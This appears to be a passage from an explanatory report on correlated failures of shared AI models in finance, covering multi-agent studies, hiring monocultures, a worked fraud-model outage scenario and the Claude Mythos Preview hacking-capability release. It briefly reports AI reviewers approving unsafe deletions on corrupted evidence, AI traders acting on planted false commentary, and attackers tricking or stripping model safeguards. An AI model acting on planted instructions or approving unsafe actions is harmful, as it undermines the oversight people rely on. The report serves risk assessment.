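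Both studies used single answers to set questions, but *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested agents on whole tasks. In each of its 18,000 missions, one agent handed its work to another. Fixed rules, rather than another AI model, determined whether each agent had met its requirements. The two agents used the same model in 6,000 missions, different models from one vendor in another 6,000, and models from different vendors in the rest. The table is calculated from the counts the paper reports for each group.

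| | Same model | Different models, same vendor | Different vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both failed, as a share of missions where either did | 90% | 74% | 79% |
| Second agent failed after the first had failed | 92% | 97% | 87% |
| Second agent failed after the first had succeeded | 1% | 21% | 6% |
| Odds ratio | about 780 | about 130 | about 107 |

When both agents used the same model, the first failed 39% of missions and the second failed 37%. They failed together on 36% of missions, compared with about 15% if their failures had been independent.

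The top row shows less joint failure for models from the same vendor (74%) than for models from different vendors (79%) because one of the same-vendor models was weak. It failed about half of its missions, many of them alone, and these solo failures reduce the overlap. The odds ratio corrects for this. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first fails by the odds that it fails when the first succeeds, so a value of 1 would mean no link. By this measure, using a different model clearly helped, but the gap between the same vendor (130) and different vendors (107) was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had predicted that changing vendor would help, but reported no reliable benefit.

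A bad handover can itself cause the second agent to fail, which makes the link look stronger. But the link persisted when agents worked side by side without seeing each other's output. The weakest link in that setup, between agents from different vendors, had an odds ratio of about 18. Some missions are also harder than others, which raises the ratio in every group, so the differences between the columns are better evidence than the size of any one ratio. The main tests used small models, including a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, so frontier agents may behave differently.

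All of this concerns errors. A second vendor can still be worth having if the first has an outage or withdraws its model, provided the two don't depend on the same cloud service.

### When every model reads the same false information

Models from different companies may fail together because they receive the same bad information. In the market simulation by Ross and colleagues, described earlier, AI traders steadied prices when their information was sound but drove prices far from the true value when they all read the same false commentary.

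With harmless commentary, every order moved the price toward the true value. With the false commentary, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% in the market that used a Gemini model, 54% in the one that used Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% in the one that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models.

Each market contained only one AI model. Since the false commentary misled all three models separately, a mixture of them would probably have gone wrong too, but the researchers did not test one. They ran the basic simulation only five times per condition, and the version with false commentary only three times. The commentary also told the traders to act on a lower estimate of the asset's value, so the result may reflect obedience to instructions as much as poor judgement. Real traders would also have other sources to consult.

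*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) applies the same idea to approvals. Suppose three AI reviewers vote on whether to delete a copy of a database, and two votes are enough to approve the deletion. A monitoring tool wrongly reports that nobody is using the copy. If all three reviewers rely on that tool, its one error can produce three approvals. If the second reviewer instead checks network traffic and the third checks the database's own records, they can outvote the first.

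In He and Yu's simulation, three reviewers with the same corrupted evidence approved 97.3% of unsafe actions when they shared a model, and 96.8% when they were labelled as different models. When they shared a model but had separate sources of evidence, only one of which was corrupted, they approved 6.7%. Labelling the reviewers with separate sources as different models made no further difference.

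These percentages follow from the simulation's assumptions and provide little evidence about real models, because no language model took part. Each reviewer was a random draw with a set chance of being misled by bad evidence, and the model labels had almost no influence. The comparison also left out faults in the model itself, which would affect all three reviewers in the design with one model and three sources. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks that others could use to test real models. Until someone does, the trading experiment is better evidence that bad information can mislead several models, and the simulation mainly shows why a deployer should count sources of evidence as well as models.

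### When copies of one model disagree

So far, different models have behaved more alike than one might expect. A European Central Bank working paper from May 2026 found the reverse, copies of one model that behaved differently. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, replaced the investors in a standard model of a run on a mutual fund with AI agents. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 must each decide whether to take their money out now or stay. An investor who leaves gets 1. An investor who stays gets

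2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the economy and W is the number of investors who leave. The 1.25 reflects the cost of selling assets in a hurry, which falls on those who stay.

Leaving is always better if θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better if θ is above about 0.77. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do. At θ = 0.6, staying yields 1.20 if nobody leaves but only about 0.79 if the other 29 all leave. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes, and the rules don't determine which to expect.

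The paper compared two kinds of agent. Q-learning agents, a simple type already common in algorithmic trading, learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds. All 30 left when θ was below about 0.56, and all stayed when it was above. The other agents were 30 separate runs of one language model, DeepSeek's R1, with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. They all made the same choice where one option was clearly better, but in the middle range some left and others stayed.

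The language-model agents' written reasoning shows why. Some expected the other agents to settle on the outcome that was best for everybody. Others expected the other agents to be cautious, treated them as equally likely to go either way, or guarded against the worst case. Each line of reasoning was consistent, and tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to switch an agent from one to another.

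This result is compatible with the studies of shared errors because it concerns a different kind of question. Leaderboard questions have one right answer and often one tempting wrong one, so models tend to choose the same answers. In the middle range of the redemption game, the right answer depends on what the others do. Where the game did have a clear answer, all 30 copies agreed.

The measured correlation between models also depends on how researchers handle repeated answers. Anand and colleagues counted individual decisions, whereas Ross and colleagues averaged five runs before comparing models, which removes much of the random variation. In the study of numerical estimates, the correlation between different models was 0.59 for single answers. For each model's average answer, it was 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods less sensitive to extreme items. The single-answer figure is closer to the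 situation of a firm that makes one large decision with a model, while the figures for averages are closer to that of a lender that makes thousands of small ones. The lender's random errors partly cancel, but the errors shared between models remain.

The split also disappeared when Anand and colleagues hid θ and gave each agent a slightly different private estimate of it. All 30 language-model agents now reasoned in the same way and left if their estimate fell below a threshold. In one case 14 stayed and 16 left, but only because their estimates lay on different sides of the threshold. News bad enough to push every estimate below it would make all 30 leave. A supervisor who had seen only the first version of the game might conclude that language models don't herd.

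The Q-learning agents had a different weakness. In a version where staying sometimes paid nothing because the fund defaulted, they learned to leave even when the economy was strong and staying paid more on average. After a few bad experiences they stopped trying to stay, so they never learned that it usually paid. Each agent learned separately, but they all made the same mistake because they had the same learning rule and similar experiences. The language-model agents compared average payoffs and were almost unaffected.

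The experiment tested one language model on a single decision, and the researchers repeated it three times. It doesn't show whether models from different companies would split in the same way.

### Evidence from hiring

Hiring offers some of the best field evidence, because one person often applies to several employers. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and others, 2022) proposes measuring shared failure by counting the people whom every system rejects. If rejections are independent, few people should be rejected everywhere, but shared errors would raise that number.

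Kim and colleagues used this measure in a simulation with real résumés and job descriptions. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that it ranked highest. If the firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm used a language model drawn at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job, all would pick the same quarter and 75% would get none. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview than using one model would, but far more than independent rankings would. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

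*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real decisions from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each position, pymetrics trained a model on how at least 50 current employees had played the games, then used it to decide which applicants to recommend. Pymetrics did not recommend 42% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

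Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all of them. For people who applied to ten, the figure was 4%. If every position independently rejected 42% of applicants, these figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. The observed rates were also well above the researchers' more careful baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate. The four-application figure is based on more than 35,000 people, but the ten-application figure is based on only 522, about 20 of whom were rejected every time.

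Few of these applicants were assessed by exactly the same model twice. But the models were built with the same vendor's method and, more importantly, used the same game results for each applicant, which pymetrics stored and reused for up to 330 days. Someone who happened to play badly once could therefore be at a disadvantage with several employers for most of a year. This is another case in which people had fewer separate chances than they might have expected, because separate models used the same evidence.

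The researchers also examined an earlier study that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that study, the share rejected everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers, suggests, based on this contrast, that market concentration matters.

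That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. The invented résumés were designed to be about equally attractive, whereas real applicants differ, so several employers who judged independently and well would still reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' ability, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about shared rejections. Their data also came from only one vendor, whose models were not language models.

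When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, each was recommended by at least 52. But people apply to only a handful of jobs. In a simulation where applicants applied more widely, within plausible limits, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

### From shared errors to shared losses

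None of these studies measured what deployers lost, and a shared wrong answer doesn't always lead to a shared loss. Two banks lose money together only if both meet the kind of case their models get wrong, act on the answer and fail to catch the mistake in time. Human review at one of them may be enough to prevent a shared loss. The agreement rate can also understate the danger. If one lender's model puts a borrower's chance of default at 1%, another's puts it at 3% and the truth is 20%, both lenders lose money even though their models gave different answers.

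Shared decisions may also change who bears a loss without changing its size. In a further simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm had one job to fill and each applicant could accept only one. When all firms used the same model, the best applicants were less likely to be hired than when firms used different ones, so employers did worse. But the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because several firms wanted them and they could choose. A count of people rejected by every firm's first screening would have shown the harm but not this benefit.

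The most important limitation of these tests is that they measure whether two models miss the same questions, while an insurer or a supervisor needs to know whether two firms will have a bad year at the same time. Suppose 1,000 banks use models that all overlook the same rare type of fraud. If these frauds are scattered across banks and over time, each bank has a small, steady loss that it can plan for, even though the models' errors are perfectly correlated. If criminals discover the weakness and exploit it everywhere in one week, all 1,000 banks have large losses at once. The models' test scores would be the same in both cases.

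## How is a scenario for the failure of a shared model built?

To estimate whether ten banks would suffer losses at the same time, and how large those losses would be, an assessor describes one failure in enough detail to calculate its consequences. The assessor chooses a shared component and a fault, identifies who depends on the component, and decides how long the fault lasts before somebody stops it. The assessor then checks what the deployers could use instead, estimates the first losses and the further losses caused by people's reactions, and argues that the scenario is severe but plausible.

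Consider an illustrative case with invented numbers. Ten banks screen payments for fraud with the same AI model. After an update the model stays online, but it begins to reject 5% of genuine payments instead of 0.5%. The other assumptions are:

- Each bank handles 1 million genuine payments a day, so the ten together handle 10 million.
- The model also stops 2,000 real frauds a day, both before and after the update.
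- A rejected payment waits until a human reviewer releases it.
- The banks have 750 reviewers between them. Besides dealing with the real frauds, each reviewer can release 80 genuine payments a day, which makes 60,000 in total. A normal day brings 50,000.

Real exercises work in much the same way, although those with detailed published findings did not involve AI. In the Bank of England's 2022 test, an attacker with inside help changed payee details at two firms at once to redirect retail payments (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023, *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test*). The 2024 test concerned a cyber attack on the data that banks use to settle transactions, when money and securities change hands. It had three versions: a suspected attack, a confirmed one and a longer one (Mackinnon and Benjamin, 2025, *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test*). Both tests were voluntary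 and exploratory, so firms could not fail them. Lloyd's (2026) reported on a London insurance market exercise in which a cyber attack cut a large broker off from the market's systems for about two weeks.

### The component and the fault

An assessor can start from a service that people can't do without, such as payments, and look for whatever the firms that provide it have in common. This is safer than picking the largest AI provider, because size is a poor guide to how much harm a failure would do. In July 2026 the Bank of England warned that smaller shared suppliers and common software components could also spread disruption to many firms at once. For the ten banks, the shared dependency might be a specialist company that few of their customers have heard of.

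The type of fault determines what the banks see and what they can do. If the model goes down, they know within minutes. If the provider withdraws it, they may get some notice, but a workaround that lasts only a few days won't be enough. An attacker who tampers with the model might make it pass certain fraudulent payments without changing its overall rejection rate. In the example, the model simply makes mistakes while still answering every request on time.

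Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that existing practice copes badly with a model that is online but wrong. UK financial firms must set an impact tolerance, the most disruption they will accept, for each important service. If a firm measures disruption only by how long a system is down, the faulty fraud model never breaches the tolerance. Shelby proposes adding a limit for correctness, beyond which the firm treats the model as failed. For example, the ten banks might declare a failure once the model has rejected more than 1% of payments for an hour.

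The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) already has a payments tolerance that would cover this fault. The FPC expects firms to complete payments by the end of the day they are due, so late payments can breach the tolerance even if every system is running.

The Bank's two tests are useful precedents because both concerned corrupted data. But the 2022 scenario began with an attack that firms had already detected and confirmed, and the Bank did not examine the controls that might have caught it. A scenario for a faulty AI model should usually start before anyone knows the model is faulty.

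### How long the fault goes on

In the example, each bank handles about 42,000 payments an hour, and the model normally rejects about 210 of them. After the update the model rejects about 2,100, so each bank would quickly notice that something had changed. But a wave of real fraud could cause a similar jump, and switching the model off would then be the worst response.

Reviewers could tell a fraud wave from a faulty update by checking a few hundred of the rejected payments. In a fraud wave, most of the extra rejections would be frauds. With the faulty update, only one rejected payment in 251 is a fraud, compared with one in 26 on a normal day. This check should take hours, but the banks must then find out whether the fault lies in their own data, their own systems or the provider's model, and somebody must have the authority to stop using the model. We assume that all this takes three days.

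The Lloyd's exercise suggests that such a delay is believable. It began with a broker that had stopped responding to requests. Of the participating managing agents (the firms that run insurance business at Lloyd's), 44% would have escalated the problem within eight hours, 36% after a day and 20% only after two or three days. A bank facing a queue of angry customers would probably escalate sooner.

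The opposite error would take longer to discover. If the model began to pass frauds it used to stop, the banks might find out only when victims complained, perhaps weeks later. Deployers may also struggle to detect such errors themselves. Shelby points out that a firm using a model through an outside provider's interface can't see inside it, and the provider may change the version without notice.

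### Who depends on the model?

Suppose six of the ten banks buy the fraud model directly, while the other four buy a payments package that contains it. If a regulator asks the banks to name their AI providers, those four may not mention the fraud model's provider. A scenario based on the banks' answers would then include 300,000 rejected payments a day instead of 500,000, and would leave four banks out of the planning.

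Shelby explains that even a single firm's map is often incomplete because AI arrives inside a vendor's product, or because a team builds it into a workflow without telling the people who keep the register of important services. The staff who check models for accuracy and fairness also often work separately from those who plan for outages. One remedy is to start with each important service and list every AI component behind it, whether the firm built it, bought it inside another product or rents it from a provider.

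Somebody must combine firms' lists to see which dependencies they share. The Financial Stability Board's October 2025 report on monitoring AI adoption suggests indicators of criticality, concentration and substitutability. In the example, criticality is how much of each bank's payment traffic relies on the model, concentration is how many banks use it, and substitutability is how quickly they could replace it. An authority needs all three, because if it knew only that ten banks used the model, it could not tell whether they were testing it on 1% of payments or using it to screen every payment.

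About a fifth of the IT incidents that affected euro-area banks began at an external supplier, according to a European Central Bank analysis covered in Playtech.ro's *Băncile pot fi date peste cap și fără hackeri*. Most major incidents had little impact. These figures cover IT in general and don't show how many incidents involved AI.

### Which providers do the authorities oversee?

The UK can bring a supplier under direct supervision by designating it a critical third party, meaning one whose failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The Treasury decides, usually on the regulators' recommendation. The regime's rules were developed in 2024, but the first designations took effect only on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). They cover units of Amazon Web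 Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle.

Google and Microsoft also supply AI models, but the list contains no company whose main business is AI models. The regulators oversee a designated company's "systemic services", according to the FCA's *Critical third parties*, so supervision may not cover everything these four companies sell. The UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) describes a regime in which the Treasury can add providers over time.

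The EU acted earlier and designated more firms, naming 19 technology companies in November 2025. British and European regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026), which also reports the EU designations. The EU's longer list isn't necessarily more useful, since neither list shows which banks would stop working if a particular supplier failed.

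Google Cloud had been under the British regime's supervision for three months when it had an outage on 20 October 2026. Customers of Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut were among those who reported problems, according to *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks* (King, 2026). *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026) attributes the outage to a power event in a single London zone, a part of Google's network meant to be able to fail separately. Designation gives regulators powers over a supplier, but the banks still share a dependency on it and remain answerable to their own customers.

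### Can the substitutes take everyone at once?

A bank's contingency plan may name a second fraud model, extra reviewers or an older system. The scenario designer has to add up what all the banks' plans require. Suppose ten banks each handle 1 million payments a day, and all name the same second provider, which has room for 4 million more. Each plan would work alone, and any four would work together, but if all ten banks switched at once, six would have no replacement.

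Extra staff raise the same problem. When the model goes wrong, each bank receives 50,000 rejected genuine payments a day and can clear 6,000, leaving 44,000 uncleared. A staffing agency with 600 trained reviewers could clear 48,000 a day, enough to cover one bank's shortfall. If all ten banks called the agency, it could clear about 11% of their combined shortfall.

In response to the 2022 test, the Bank told firms to check the capacity of any backup system they intended to use and to test rerouting payments at scale. The FPC also changed its tolerance after that test because firms sometimes cannot restore a service until a third party recovers. It expects them to prepare other ways to limit the harm when this happens. In the Lloyd's exercise, 84% of managing agents expected to stay within their impact tolerances, but Lloyd's noted that manual workarounds were hard to scale up if the disruption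 lasted a long time or affected several brokers. The 84% figure applies to the failure of one broker and may be much too high if several fail at once.

Many banks screened payments with fixed rules before they had AI, and a bank that still maintains those rules has a fallback. Shelby argues that if the bank has shut the old system down and moved the staff who understood it, the fallback exists only in its documents and the bank should class the model as irreplaceable. A bank can test its fallback by running the service on it for a while. According to Neely, Monzo, a British online bank, has gone further and built a completely separate backup bank. This protects strongly against an outage, but it would not help against a faulty fraud model if both banks used it.

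### Blocked payments and the backlog

With the faulty model, the ten banks reject 5% of 10 million genuine payments, or 500,000 a day. Reviewers release 60,000. The number of payments waiting after t days is

(500,000 − 60,000) × t = 440,000 × t,

which is 1.32 million after three days. Clearing them by hand would take far longer than creating them. Once the model is working again, the reviewers have 50,000 normal cases a day and room for 10,000 more, so the backlog would last 132 days.

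A repaired model could clear the backlog much faster. If the banks put the waiting payments through it again, it would release the nine in ten that were wrongly rejected. About 132,000 would remain for the reviewers, or 13 days' work. But the banks must first trust a model that has just failed, and they need accurate records of which payments customers made. The 2022 test also pointed to the need for clean data. In the 2024 test, participants acknowledged that getting outside assurance that it was safe to reconnect might take longer than their impact tolerances allowed. A scenario should therefore state how long it would take to repair the model and how long it would take to trust it again.

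During the fault, the reviewers can release only 12% of the genuine payments that arrive in their queue, so someone has to choose which. In the 2024 test, some participants believed that the duty to treat customers fairly prevented them from prioritising some customers' payments. The FCA disagreed. It thought firms should consider prioritising the payments that matter most for markets and financial stability, and that rigidly working through the queue in order was more likely to breach that duty. Some participants chose to process no payments during the disruption, because manual payments would make the records harder to reconcile later. A designer who assumes that every bank will use its full manual capacity may therefore be too optimistic.

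For comparison, suppose the model has a plain outage for the same three days. The banks can hold every payment, release every payment without screening, or go back to their old rules. Those rules reject 2% of genuine payments and miss half of the frauds the model would have stopped.

| What happens for three days | Genuine payments completed, as a share of those sent | Genuine payments waiting at the end | Extra frauds let through |
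|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model stays in use | 95.6% | 1.32 million | 0 |
| Outage, banks hold everything | 0.6% | 29.8 million | 0 |
| Outage, banks use the old rules | 98.6% | 420,000 | 3,000 |
| Outage, banks release everything | 100% | 0 | 6,000 |

For a bank that has no fallback and refuses to let payments through unscreened, the outage is far worse than the silent fault. If the banks have kept their old rules, the outage blocks fewer payments than the silent fault, because everyone knows about it and switches to those rules at once. The banks could also switch during the silent fault, but only once they recognised it, and each day of delay adds 300,000 payments to the queue.

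The table also shows why no single measure is enough. Releasing every payment looks perfect if the banks count only completed payments. Eurasia Review's *When One Technology Provider Fails, How Many Banks Can Still Pay?*, an opinion article from October 2026, proposes counting "safe-payment throughput", the legitimate payments that banks complete without weakening their required controls. By that measure, the unscreened payments would not count. Regulators would have to decide, preferably before an incident, whether screening by the old rules is good enough for a payment to count.

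### Second-round effects in the example

Customers whose payments fail often try again. Suppose half of them retry after each rejection, and the model rejects the same payment every time. With A = 500,000 and λ = 0.5, the earlier formula for reactions, L = A / (1 − λ), gives 1 million rejections a day, double the original number. Unless the banks can recognise the repeats, 940,000 cases a day join the queue. Reviewers may later release both copies of a payment, paying the recipient twice. Lloyd's identified duplicate payments as a risk of manual workarounds in its own exercise.

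Reviewers who find only one fraud in 251 cases may also be tempted to approve payments without checking them properly. A bank might even release its whole queue to calm its customers. Every real fraud in the queue would then go through, and criminals who heard about it would attempt more.

If the average delayed payment is £250, recipients are short of £330 million after three days, and some will miss payments of their own. Capital protects a bank against losses but does not get delayed payments moving. Banks can help by extending overdrafts or providing emergency cash, as Breeden and Mackinnon recommend. In the 2024 test, the banks that provided the disrupted services could lend to their customers, but they could not be sure of meeting demand in a long incident because they did not know enough about how much those customers would need. Customers who could not get cash might have to sell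 assets quickly, which could push prices down for everyone else.

Mackinnon and Benjamin suggest that firms trace a route from the first disruption to financial instability and look for warning signs on it. They divide the signs into three kinds: operational, such as a service that firms can't replace; financial, such as rising funding costs; and loss of confidence, such as firms hoarding cash. For the ten banks, the route might run from blocked wages to unpaid rent, then to news reports and customers moving their deposits. Each link needs its own evidence, because a designer who assumes that every customer panics can make any fault end in a crisis.

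Precautions can spread disruption too. A bank that suspects an attack may cut its connection to a shared service. That may stop the attack from spreading, but it can also stop manual workarounds that need the connection. Mackinnon and Benjamin encourage firms to explore keeping a reduced connection. In the example, a bank could stop the AI model from blocking payments but keep recording its scores to compare them with the old rules.

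### What makes a scenario severe but plausible?

UK rules require financial firms to plan for "severe but plausible" disruption. The phrase excludes trivial and absurd events, but no formula defines it, so scenario designers have to use judgement for everything in between. They can make that judgement easier to challenge by listing what has to go wrong and changing one assumption at a time.

The 2024 test materials include a list of amplifiers for this purpose, such as duration, time of day, the number of firms affected, the state of the markets and media coverage. Applied to the ten banks, small changes to the example give these results after three days, unless the duration itself changes:

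- On the base assumptions, 1.32 million payments are waiting.
- If payday raises traffic by half throughout, 2.07 million are waiting.
- If the banks double their reviewing capacity, 1.14 million are waiting.
- If they stop the fault in a day and a half, 660,000 are waiting.

Doubling the number of reviewers therefore reduces the backlog by only 14%, while halving the time halves it. For a fault this large, the banks would do better to spend money on detecting and diagnosing it than on more reviewers. For a small fault, more reviewers would be the better use of money. The existing reviewers can cope with a rejection rate of up to 0.6%. At 0.7%, the queue grows by 10,000 a day, and 125 more reviewers would stop it growing.

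In the base case, an update reaches all ten banks at once, which requires no attack or unusual behaviour. But a careful provider would release the update to a few customers first, and a careful bank would have an automatic limit on rejections. The scenario assumes that both safeguards are missing or fail, and the designer should say so. The Bank makes a similar assumption in its own tests. In the 2026 speech *Operational resilience in a rapidly changing world*, Oakes, a member of the FPC, explains that the scenarios usually assume that controls have failed, so that firms concentrate on response and recovery. This is a sensible way to test recovery, but it doesn't show how likely the failure is or whether better prevention would be cheaper.

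What counts as plausible can also change. In its July 2026 report on financial stability, the Bank warned that frontier AI may make faster, larger and more correlated cyber disruption credible. The Bank expects future tests to give more weight to incidents that hit several firms at once. The outage of 20 October is a precedent for one technical fault reaching several large banks on the same day, but not for an AI model going wrong unnoticed.

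### The dispute over a separate AI stress test

The Treasury Committee called for AI stress tests on 20 January 2026 and warned that regulators were failing to manage the risks, according to Gerace (2026), in *BOE, FCA must stress-test AI risks to financial system, lawmakers say*. The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

In reply, Breeden rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". Besides the scenario work described earlier, the letter cites regular surveys, meetings with firms, and the AI Consortium, a group of outside experts that is studying concentration among model providers. The Bank was also working with foreign authorities on simulations to find out when AI trading agents might herd. The Bank said Treasury officials were still gathering evidence on designation. The committee welcomed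 some of this but criticised the Treasury for not committing to designate major AI and cloud companies before the end of 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

The Bank was doing more than waiting, but its surveys and internal analysis didn't meet the committee's request for a test, in which firms would have to work out their own responses. The closest thing firms could already use was the pair of AI-attacker scenarios mentioned earlier. They come from the Dynamic Scenario Library, published in October 2025 by the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a partnership of financial firms and authorities. Because both scenarios involve an attacker, a bank could prepare thoroughly for them and still have no plan for a fraud model that goes wrong by itself.

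The Bank's next exercise comes closer in one respect, because it tests disruption at a cloud provider and other third parties, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. The Bank launched the exercise, known as CORST26, in April 2026 and expects to publish the findings in summer 2027. The plan was to use the same scenario in SIMEX26, the 2026 edition of a simulation that brings together about 40 of the most important financial firms and infrastructure operators. In CORST, firms report from their desks how they would respond, whereas in SIMEX, as Oakes describes it, firms and authorities work through a realistic incident together. The previous simulation, in 2024, concerned an infrastructure failure that required a total shutdown, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024).

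A global cloud failure would take many AI models offline, so CORST26 could show whether firms have workable substitutes and whether too many rely on the same ones. A separate test of an AI outage might therefore add little. The committee's case for an AI-specific test is strongest for a model that stays online but gives wrong answers, which the published outline doesn't include. The Bank could address much of that case without a new programme by adding a version with a faulty model to its existing tests, as it added longer and more certain attacks to the 2024 scenario.

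The Bank may still be changing its position. In October 2026, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering such a test. The July designations only partly met the committee's other request.

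## How is a scenario for a sudden jump in AI capability built?

To build a scenario for a sudden jump in AI capability, the assessor has to begin with what the new model can do, then work out who will get hold of it and how quickly everyone else can adjust. The fraud-model scenario starts with a component that ten banks share and ends once somebody has repaired it and cleared up the damage. A capability jump doesn't follow that pattern, because the new model may work as its provider intended, many of the firms it endangers have never used it, and nobody can take the new ability back once it has spread.

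Firms suffer together because they have other things in common, such as the operating systems, browsers and code libraries most of them run, or loans to the same kinds of company.

An example with invented numbers shows how this makes breaches at different firms correlated. Suppose each of 1,000 firms has a 0.5% chance of a serious breach in an ordinary year and a 5.5% chance in a year when attackers gain a powerful new tool, which happens one year in ten. Each firm's average chance is again 1% (0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5%). But about five firms suffer a breach in an ordinary year and about 55 in a year with a new tool, even if no firm uses AI. The example assumes that the risk falls back afterwards, but in practice attackers would keep the tool and the risk would stay high until firms improved their defences.

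### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), reports that the model scored 84% on a test of writing attacks against the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2% for the previous leader. Anthropic said that it had not trained the model for this and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* also links hacking ability to the length of the software tasks that models can complete. So an assessor can't wait for a provider to announce a hacking tool, because any model that is much better at programming might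 also be much better at hacking.

Anthropic and selected organisations used the model to look for flaws before attackers could. The Bank of England's July 2026 report on financial stability collects some of the results:

- By 22 May, Anthropic had identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and disclosed 1,596 of them to the people who maintain 281 projects.
- Palo Alto Networks, a security company, usually records fewer than five flaws a month in its own products. Its May update covered 26, most of which AI models had found.
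- Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 bugs in a month, around 20 times its normal rate.

According to Pape, in *IMF calls Mythos a systemic risk*, Mozilla said that Mythos found 271 flaws in one evaluation of Firefox, compared with 22 bugs in an earlier collaboration that used Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic had disclosed only about 7% of its candidate flaws. Some of the rest may be false alarms, and others may be waiting for somebody to check them, so the total is a better measure of the model's output than of how many real flaws exist. The companies were also early users with good reason to search hard, and may not be typical of software suppliers. A twentyfold rise in bug fixes at Mozilla does not mean twenty times as much work for firms that use its browser, because one update can contain hundreds of fixes.

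It is also unclear how long the surge will last. Adrian and colleagues mention a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that more than a million automated tests had missed. If models are mainly clearing out old mistakes, the flow of fixes should eventually slow. It may not if each stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed and programmers keep writing new ones. The Bank tells firms to plan for a lasting increase. That is the more prudent assumption, although a few months of figures aren't enough to show that it is correct.

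### The Bank of England's three drivers

One of the three drivers of the Bank's scenarios is how much further AI improves. The same improvement may help attackers more than defenders, because an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw, while a defender has to deal with many more, including flaws in suppliers' systems. In the spring of 2026, the best models were strong at finding and ranking weaknesses and at attacking test systems, but had not been shown to be capable of reliable, covert attacks on well-defended targets. The Bank advises firms not to assume that this limit will last.

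Another driver is how fast the technology reaches malicious users. Providers restrict access to their most capable models or add safeguards against harmful requests. An attacker might trick the safeguards, take over a legitimate customer's account, steal the model or wait for a comparable open-weight model. The Bank cites evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, that open-weight models may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months and that safeguards on open-weight models are often easy to remove. A scenario designer can use this as a rough timetable, in which an open-weight equivalent of a model restricted in April might appear between August and December. It could become a practical threat sooner, because open-weight models are cheaper to run.

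The remaining driver is how quickly firms adapt. For each reported flaw, somebody has to check that it is real, judge how serious it is, find the affected systems, obtain a fix, test it and install it without stopping the service. If AI speeds up only the discovery of flaws, reports pile up at the slower steps. A good model alone doesn't solve this. Firms told regulators that the value of frontier models in cyber defence depended less on the model than on the tools, controls and data around it, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* (2026).

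### The three scenarios of July 2026

The Bank describes three ways in which these drivers might combine and gives no probability for any of them.

| | Best case | Middle case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to attack | No rapid gains, and no rapid spread to malicious users | Improves, but can't reliably attack well-defended targets at scale without human help | Improves rapidly and reaches malicious users quickly |
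| Firms' response | Major firms and suppliers fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them at scale | Large firms and major suppliers adapt, but others lag behind | Firms adapt too slowly |
| Backlog of unfixed flaws | Broadly stable | Not the main source of danger | Rises sharply |
| Main danger | Constant strain, and outages caused by the fixes themselves | Trouble at a shared supplier, component or utility disrupts many firms | Attackers use the same or similar flaws against many firms at once |

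All three cases involve much more frequent and urgent fixing of flaws than before, which leads to more errors. Even in the best case, firms may come to rely on a handful of AI providers to find and fix their flaws. An outage at one of those providers could then weaken many firms' defences at once, which is the kind of shared-model failure described in the previous section.

In the middle case, a bank's own efforts offer limited protection. It might fix every flaw in its systems within a day and still be unable to take payments because its telecoms company is down. Even if no attack on the company succeeded, a precautionary shutdown would interrupt the same customers. In the worst case, suppliers may also be unable to support all their clients at once, so some firms would have to act before anyone has tested the fixes properly.

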